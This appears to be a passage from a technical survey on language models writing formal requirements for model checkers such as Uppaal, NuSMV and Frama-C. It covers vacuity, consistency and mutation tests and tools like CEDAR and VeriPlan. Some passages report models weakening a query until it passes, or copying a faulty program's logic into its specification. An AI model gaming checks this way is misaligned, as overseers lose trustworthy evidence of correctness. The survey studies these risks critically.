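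Uppaal also proved two of Claude's predictions wrong. Claude had built a model of a network that must deliver messages on time, and predicted that a certain clock error would cause a missed deadline in 1 of 64 cases. Uppaal found a second failing case. In another session, the user asked about an existing model of a well-known protocol. Claude predicted that removing a time limit would let two processes use a shared resource at once. Uppaal showed that they still could not, but that the system could now get stuck.

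In these examples Claude misjudged what a model implies, which a model checker can work out. If Claude had instead misunderstood the network standard when it built the model, Uppaal would have correctly calculated the consequences of that misunderstanding. Each case study is also a single session, and Dolog and colleagues call their conclusions judgements rather than measurements.

### Faults that agreement hides

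The double meaning of "up" is a shared misreading. The nursery robot could have three other faults that its check would also miss:

- Nobody wrote a requirement about toys on the floor, so a controller that vacuums them up passes.
- The list of propositions includes *awake* but nothing about where the baby is. Even a language model that understood the parents could not express the condition they had in mind.
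- The environment model assumes that a baby who is awake stays awake. The first controller, which checks only once, would then have passed.

People make these mistakes too. A single author who forgets the toys when writing the steps will probably forget them again when writing the requirements.

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, note that a well-formed formal description can still describe the wrong system, for instance because a condition is too weak. Yet they count a description as semantically correct if it passes the model checker TLC. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, warn against inferring correctness from passing a check in chip design, since a generated assertion or proof can pass the tools' checks without capturing everything the designers intended.

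Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model that may edit the requirement as well as the automaton can "weaken a query until it passes" ("query" is Uppaal's term for a requirement). Such a change can look reasonable, as in the conveyor belt example. The requirement that every box is eventually sorted failed because the Uppaal model allows part of the machine to stay idle forever. The version that passed requires every box to be in the right place whenever the system has completely stopped, so a belt that never stops would also pass. Here the change was harmless because Uppaal also confirmed that the belt can reach the intended final state, but an unattended repair loop might not include that check.

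### Plans translated by one model

PlanBench is a set of planning problems with plans that are known to work or fail. Ramani and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to judge the plans. In one, the language model wrote the NuSMV code and the LTL formula, and they used NuSMV's result as the judgment. In the other, they asked the language model directly whether the plan was valid.

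| | GPT-4o with NuSMV | GPT-4o asked directly | GPT-5 with NuSMV | GPT-5 asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 34.6% | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Correct verdicts, where there was one | 52.1% | 80.4% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Invalid plans among those accepted | 40.8% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

If missing verdicts count as failures, the NuSMV method judged 34% of all plans correctly with GPT-4o and 89% with GPT-5. The published figures can also be used to estimate the miss rate *m* from the earlier calculation. Among plans that received a verdict, GPT-4o's translations let through about 40% of the invalid ones, and GPT-5's less than 1%. Most of GPT-5's errors were false alarms.

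Both language models were more accurate when asked directly, so on these problems the translation introduced more errors than the model checker removed. The formal approach does produce a model and a formula that people can inspect, unlike a one-word answer such as "valid".

GPT-5's low miss rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the plans came with the benchmark and the problem descriptions spell out the goal and the conditions for each action. GPT-5 only had to translate clear text. It didn't have to work out what a user wanted or write a plan, and the mistake in the nursery example happened during those earlier steps.

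### Requirements that copy a faulty program

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when a language model can see the program that its requirement will test. They collected 1,403 small C programs written by people for programming contests, 903 of which were wrong. They gave the model the problem statement and one program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal requirement. The verification tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program satisfied it. If the requirement is faithful to the problem statement, the proof should fail for every wrong program.

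| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | 83 | 33 | 69 |
| … because the requirement followed the program's error | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| … because the requirement was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Correct programs that passed (of 500) | 73 | 126 | 78 |
| Share of passes that were wrong | 53% | 21% | 47% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, more than half of the programs that passed were wrong, partly because the collection contains so many wrong programs. Even with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, the wrong ones would make up 39%, 13% and 33% of those that passed. Only 4% to 9% of the wrong programs passed, but few correct programs passed either, often because the requirement contained a syntax error or Frama-C could not complete the proof. The earlier calculation assumed that every correct automaton passes. When many correct automata fail,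 even a small number of missed errors can make up much of what passes.

Checking could reject a wrong program even when the requirement was also wrong. For each language model, Wang and colleagues classified the requirement as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

One of their examples shows why a requirement copied from the program is easier to prove. The problem defines a growing diamond of cells by adding a border at each step, and asks for the number of cells at step *n*. A correct program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a requirement with the same formula, which Frama-C proved at once. When it also saw the problem statement, it wrote a requirement that described the step-by-step definition. This was closer to the problem, but Frama-C could not complete the proof. If the program had wrongly returned 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 2, a requirement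 copied from it would have passed just as easily.

Further rounds of correction helped overall but not always. With feedback from Frama-C and a language model acting as judge, the share of wrong programs with a faithful requirement rose from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, that share peaked after the first round and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that continued repair can bring the requirement closer to the faulty code.

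They switched off the models' thinking mode, so the same models might do better with it on. They also sorted the requirements automatically, using test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judges. But people had written the faulty programs, so these errors came from the code in the prompt rather than from a language model repeating its own mistake. A language model that writes requirements for its own controller could also copy errors from it if its prompt includes the controller, and could repeat any misreading of the task.

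### CEDAR: learning the skill and the constraint from one model

Chen and colleagues built CEDAR to control a player in the video game Minecraft. An instruction such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night" contains a skill and a constraint, and CEDAR learns an automaton for each. The automata read a sequence of events and either accept or reject it:

1. GPT-5.5 helps choose the relevant events from 1,429 available symbols, such as mining diamond ore or the arrival of night.
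2. A learning algorithm asks GPT-5.5 whether particular sequences fit the instruction, and builds an automaton from the answers.
3. For a skill, the player tries out the automaton in the game. If the result does not match what the automaton predicts, the run goes back to the algorithm as a counterexample. For a constraint, a person can supply counterexamples.
4. CEDAR intersects the skill automaton A_g with the constraint automaton A_c. The result accepts exactly the sequences that both accept: L(A_g ∩ A_c) = L(A_g) ∩ L(A_c).

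For diamonds and sleep, the two automata have 7 and 9 states. Their intersection could have 63 states, but the player can reach only 17.

The model checker used in the checks described so far would reject the diamond skill because some of its runs continue through the night, whereas the intersection removes those runs and keeps the rest. A complete contradiction between the skill and the constraint would still be detected, because no run would remain, but the intersection enforces any misreading they share.

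The learning algorithm allows for some wrong answers from GPT-5.5 by treating two histories as equivalent if GPT-5.5 gives the same answers for most of their continuations. If each answer is wrong independently with probability η, two equivalent histories will still get different answers for a share 2η(1 − η) of the continuations, which is 18% when η is 10%, so the algorithm tolerates about that much disagreement. This handles scattered errors but not consistent ones. If GPT-5.5 interprets "sleep at night" as permitting mining a few more blocks before bed, it will accept every such sequence, and the constraint automaton will permit them too.

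Running the automaton in the game provides a second source of information, at least for skills. The game shows whether the player has a diamond, even if GPT-5.5 is wrong about how to find one. When Chen and colleagues deliberately damaged correct skill automata, play exposed the damage 94% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore. The game cannot show that the user wanted the player in bed by nightfall, so only a person can correct a misread constraint.

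Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two systems in which a language model writes programs for the player. They also tested versions of both with an assertion that the player must sleep if it is night. Each method had five trials:

| Method | Found a diamond | Kept to the constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager with assertion | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CodeAct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
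| CodeAct with assertion | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CEDAR | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The assertions take effect only when a program returns control, so a long-running program can keep mining after dark. CEDAR tracks the constraint at every event.

With only five trials per method, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 48% to 100% for CEDAR and 0% to 52% for each of the others. If CEDAR and another method were equally good, all five successes in their ten trials would come from the same method less than 1% of the time, so CEDAR's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Whether a run followed the constraint was judged using assertions written by experts, so the five successes are evidence that the learned constraint was close to what those experts meant. Agreement between two automata learned from GPT-5.5 could not have shown this.

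It is less clear how much GPT-5.5 contributed to this result. Chen and colleagues write that they used no human counterexamples in the comparisons with other systems, yet the only sleep-at-night automaton they describe needed eight, all from one author. If the player in the five trials used that automaton, a person had already corrected the constraint, and we can infer little from the result about what GPT-5.5 would achieve alone. Constraints for two other instructions, to mine minerals only at night and to stay in a particular forest, needed five and four human counterexamples respectively.

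Chen and colleagues guarantee that the combined automaton obeys both learned automata exactly, but not that either one captures every part of the instruction. A missing event can silently remove a clause. For example, without an event for having three cobblestones, no automaton can require three. Chen and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5 and the person who supplies counterexamples may misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way, so that the counterexamples would reinforce the error. They do not regard the learned constraints as certified safety requirements, and consider them insufficient for physical robots without independently validated requirements and sensors.

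## Testing the requirements themselves

A model checker can find requirements that contradict each other or never apply, using the same method it uses on automata. Neither check depends on what the user meant. Misreadings like the one in the nursery are harder to find, because the requirement has neither fault but doesn't match the user's intent.

### Contradictions

A consistency test checks whether at least one run in the environment model satisfies all the requirements Φ₁ to Φₙ together. An engineer lets the controller output anything at any step and has the model checker test the claim ¬(Φ₁ ∧ … ∧ Φₙ). If the claim fails, the counterexample is a run that satisfies every requirement. If it holds, the requirements contradict each other in this environment, and no automaton can satisfy them all.

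The fifteen driving requirements pass this test, because a car that goes straight at every step satisfies all of them on an empty road where the light is always green. Yet no controller can satisfy them in the complete environment model. Passing the test requires only one satisfying run, which is a much weaker condition than having a controller that copes with everything the environment can do. Slugs, the program in INPROVF's repair loop, checks whether such a controller exists.

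A consistency test can't detect requirements that are too weak. For example, the requirement "if there is a stop sign, eventually stop", or □(*stop sign* → ◇*stop*), is consistent in a model without stop signs because every run satisfies it.

### Conditions that never arise

Beer and colleagues introduced vacuity detection in 1997. They reported that about a fifth of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and found that such a pass always pointed to a real problem. Their algorithm was efficient but covered only some formulas. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, extended the idea to more expressive ones.

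The test takes a requirement that has passed, together with the product automaton. It replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the requirement harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the stricter formula also holds, the replaced part made no difference to the pass. For the stop-sign requirement there are two replacements to try. In the first two columns below, the car stops only at stop signs:

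| Formula | Road without stop signs | Road with stop signs | Road with stop signs, car never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(*stop sign* → ◇*stop*) | holds | holds | holds |
| □(*stop sign* → false) | **holds** | fails | fails |
| □(true → ◇*stop*) | fails | fails | **holds** |

The second formula means there is never a stop sign, so the pass in the first column is vacuous. The third means the car keeps stopping whatever the signs show, so it detects the always-stop controller. Only the middle column shows a real pass. The same test would catch a naming mismatch, such as a requirement that refers to *cross road* when the controller's action is called *walk across road*.

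In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi trace vacuous passes to faults in the model, its environment or the property, and somebody has to find out which. A vacuous pass may also need no repair, as when a stop-sign rule passes at a junction that has only traffic lights. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out that users don't regard every vacuity as a problem and may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

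The vacuity test doesn't detect that the requirement lacks a deadline for stopping. A car that halts a kilometre after the stop sign still passes non-vacuously, because the sign appears and the car stops in response.

### Breaking the automaton on purpose

Mutation testing starts with an automaton that passes every requirement. An engineer makes altered copies, usually with one change each, and counts how many fail at least one requirement. The copies that still pass are useful because they show which changes the requirements don't detect.

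Take the pedestrian's final controller. It looks when the light is green, then stays in *Looked* until the light is green and crosses. It satisfies □(*cross* → *green*) and □◇*green* → ◇*cross*. Here are six altered copies:

| Changed state | What the copy does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Looked* | crosses whatever the light shows | rejected |
| *Looked* | crosses only on red | rejected |
| *Looked* | never crosses | rejected |
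| *Waiting* | moves on at green without looking | passes |
| *Across* | crosses again whenever the light is green | passes |
| *Waiting* | looks at once, even on red | passes |

The requirements reject three of the six altered copies of the controller. The fourth copy passes because no requirement covers looking. Adding □¬*cross* ∨ ((¬*cross*) U *look*) forbids crossing before the pedestrian has looked, so this copy is rejected. Rejecting the fifth copy takes □(*cross* → ○□¬*cross*), which allows at most one crossing. The original controller satisfies both additions, and the requirements now reject five of the six copies. The last copy is harmless, since the pedestrian still looks first and crosses on green. Rejecting every copy is therefore the wrong target, and a person has to judge each copy that passes.

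Mutation testing treats the original controller as correct, which it may not be. This pedestrian looks once, and if the light then stays red for an hour, she crosses at the next green without looking again. The earlier repair sent her back to *Waiting* on red, which would make her look again. That controller is more careful, but it fails the second requirement, while the original satisfies all of them.

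Dolog and colleagues recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model. They and Claude did this with Fischer's protocol. In the session described earlier, Claude removed a time limit from the protocol. The resulting version could get stuck, but it never let two processes use the shared resource at once, so it would have passed if that had been the only requirement. Another version, with one "greater than" changed to "greater than or equal", did break this requirement, and Uppaal returned a six-step counterexample.

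Replacing the whole controller with a crude one can be just as informative. In another session, Claude built a model of a storm-water pond, and Uppaal learned a controller for its outlet. Operating the outlet at random caused overflows about as rarely as the learned controller did, but only because the pond was nearly empty, with an average level of 0.22 metres compared with 1.32 metres under the learned controller. A requirement about overflow alone therefore can't distinguish the two controllers.

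*CaMeLoT* includes a similar test with a security agent that has to isolate a compromised computer. The test has seven rules and one broken plan for each, and the model checker rejected all seven plans. This confirms that each formula can fail, but it is weak evidence about other faults because the researchers designed each plan to break a particular rule. Changing steps at random would be a harder test.

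### Limiting what the language model can write

Some systems try to prevent bad requirements instead of finding them afterwards. In *CaMeLoT*, the language model picks from ten typed obligations, such as "*a* requires an eventual *b*" or "after *a*, *b* never occurs", and fills in the names of the agent's tools, but never writes a formula itself. Ordinary code rejects obligations with unknown names and compiles the others into computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that can also state that something remains possible.

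The researchers compared this with direct generation on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle email, banking and travel. A task counts as clean if every formula has valid syntax and uses only known names:

| Method | Clean tasks | Valid formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano writes CTL | 12 of 97 | 182 of 655 |
| GPT-4.1 mini writes CTL | 79 of 97 | 574 of 612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes CTL | 94 of 97 | 551 of 554 |
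| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes CTL | 96 of 97 | 493 of 494 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 picks obligations | 97 of 97 | 182 of 182 |

GPT-4.1 nano mostly invented names. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the restriction prevented only one bad formula, so by this measure it helps a stronger model only a little. Haiku also produced far fewer requirements when it picked obligations, and the comparison doesn't measure whether the other 300 or so were useful.

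Valid formulas can still be wrong. Haiku's list of required actions exactly matched the benchmark's solution for 85 of the 97 tasks (87.6%), but for only three quarters of the banking tasks. One banking task is to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The compiled formula requires that a password change still be possible after the check. *CaMeLoT*'s model of a plan drops the conditions of "if" statements and treats both branches as possible, so a plan that changes the password only when nothing looks suspicious would satisfy the formula.

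*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) adds a step in which the user approves the requirements. GPT-4 sorts the rules in a request into six kinds, such as fixed times and sequences, and uses a template to write an LTL formula for each. It then translates the rules back into English. The user ticks the correct ones and can request new versions of the others. Only ticked rules reach the model checker.

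Twelve people used VeriPlan for tasks such as planning a week or cooking for guests. They rated VeriPlan significantly higher on performance, usefulness and satisfaction than a version without the rule translator. Five gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it had misinterpreted their rules and they couldn't correct it. These ratings reflect users' impressions, and Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the ticked rules were correct.

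The printed templates give some reason for doubt:

| English rule | Formula | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| The meatballs cannot be cooked until the ingredients are mixed | □((¬*brown*) U *mix*) | Browning may happen only during mixing, and mixing must recur forever |
| There is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm | □(*Wednesday* ∧ *6 pm*) → ◇*dinner* | If it is always Wednesday at 6 pm, there is dinner at some point |

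A user who sees only the English would approve both. The first formula forbids the obvious recipe of mixing and then browning. A consistency test would find this fault if the cook does one thing at a time and another requirement is that the meatballs get browned. A vacuity test would find the fault in the second formula, because time passes and the condition is never true. Moving the bracket would not fully repair that formula, since a dinner on Saturday would still satisfy it.

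People can also weaken a requirement that is correct. VeriPlan has a slider for the strictness of each rule, and it is less likely to check a plan against a rule with a low setting. In a hospital task, one participant set the slider to 70% for the rule that nobody walks without an escort.

### Comparing requirements with fixed rules

Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, test generated formulas against safety rules written in advance. Their test is language inclusion. If φ is the generated formula and ψ a fixed rule, every run that satisfies φ must also satisfy ψ:

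Words(φ) ⊆ Words(ψ).

A program converts the generated formula and the rule into Büchi automata and searches for a run that satisfies the formula but violates the rule. If the formula is ◇*cross* and the rule is □(*cross* → *green*), a run in which the agent crosses on red is a counterexample. The formula ◇*cross* ∧ □(*cross* → *green*) passes because it includes the rule. In Li and colleagues' system, one instance of GPT-4 interprets the counterexample and another revises the formula.

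A test of this method used 50 driving instructions and a single safety rule. Only one of the first drafts complied with the rule. The reported violation rate after revision was 0%, but that covers only the 36 instructions for which the system produced output. The other 14 failed because a tool crashed or could not convert the formula, no compliant formula existed, or the loop reached its limit of 25 rounds.

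The 0% follows from the design, since the system releases a formula only after it has passed. Li and colleagues also ran two versions that each lacked one of the language-model assistants. Both reached 0% too, but they produced output for only about 5% of the instructions.

An inclusion test checks only whether every run that satisfies a formula also obeys the fixed rules. If the only rule is □(*cross* → *green*), a formula that requires the pedestrian to cross on green in front of an ambulance passes. A self-contradictory formula also passes, because no run satisfies it and so none can count as a violation. Formulas therefore need a consistency test as well.

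The fixed rules need testing as well. Li and colleagues' rule has the form □A → □(*straight 1 km* ∧ *arrive at destination*). A is false only when the car turns right and goes straight for 500 metres in the same step, without turning left. That never happens on an ordinary drive, so A always holds and the car would have to be arriving at its destination at every moment. If the experiment used this formula, that would explain why nearly every first draft failed.

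The formula that Li and colleagues present as the compliant final result also breaks the printed rule. A car that never turns and never goes straight can satisfy the formula but violates the rule. Presumably at least one of the two is misprinted. The final formula also fails to enforce the instruction's first step, going straight for 200 metres. The revised clause requires the car to do this eventually or never, which is true of every run. Removing a requirement cannot help a formula pass an inclusion test, because it can only add to the runs the formula allows. Li and colleagues nevertheless report 88% agreement in meaning between their formulas and the instructions.

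If a controller already exists, it is simpler to check it directly against the fixed rules. Mistakes in the generated formula then don't affect those checks. Inclusion is more useful when a program will compute the controller from the formula, as Li and colleagues intend.

### What people can judge

The nursery requirement, □(*vacuum* → *awake*), could pass all these tests and still be wrong. It is consistent, its condition arises, and it rejects a controller that vacuums while the baby sleeps. But only the parents know that by "up" they meant out of the room, not just awake. They may not be able to read the formula, and an English translation might repeat the word "up". They would see the mistake at once if they were shown a run in which the robot vacuums beside a cot with the baby awake in it.

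*Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* notes that most model checkers return a run only when a requirement fails. When a requirement passes, an engineer can again get a run by checking a false claim, such as that no stop sign ever appears. The run then shows what the car does after a stop sign. Asking for a run in which the car also keeps driving for twenty steps after the sign would expose the missing deadline. If a language model proposes two readings of an instruction, the model checker can find a run that satisfies one but not the other, and the user decides whether to allow that run.

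Example runs show only what the propositions describe, so the cot appears only if there is a proposition for it. A small sample can also miss mistakes in a requirement. If the requirement misclassifies 10% of runs, ten random examples will miss the mistake about 35% of the time. Runs near the boundary between allowed and forbidden are better examples than random ones.

There is some evidence that people can use examples. CEDAR's constraints improved after a person supplied counterexamples. In the session on Fischer's protocol, a newcomer to model checking learned more from breaking the protocol than from the verdict "satisfied", but Dolog and colleagues report only that session.

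Raw counterexamples can be hard to read, but a language model asked to explain them may get them wrong. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers, one of which tested such explanations from GPT-4o and the smaller LLaVA 1.5. A considerable number of the explanations were wrong. Both models are old, but a fixed program that describes each state in words, like the one in INPROVF, avoids the risk altogether.

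Newcomb and Ochoa also found that several papers test whether a generated model compiles but mostly don't test whether it means the right thing. Researchers who do check the meaning often inspect each model by hand, which limits how many they can cover. The review calls for user studies of ease of use and trust. It would be at least as useful to show people the same wrong requirement as a formula, an English sentence and an example run, and count how often they notice the mistake in each form.
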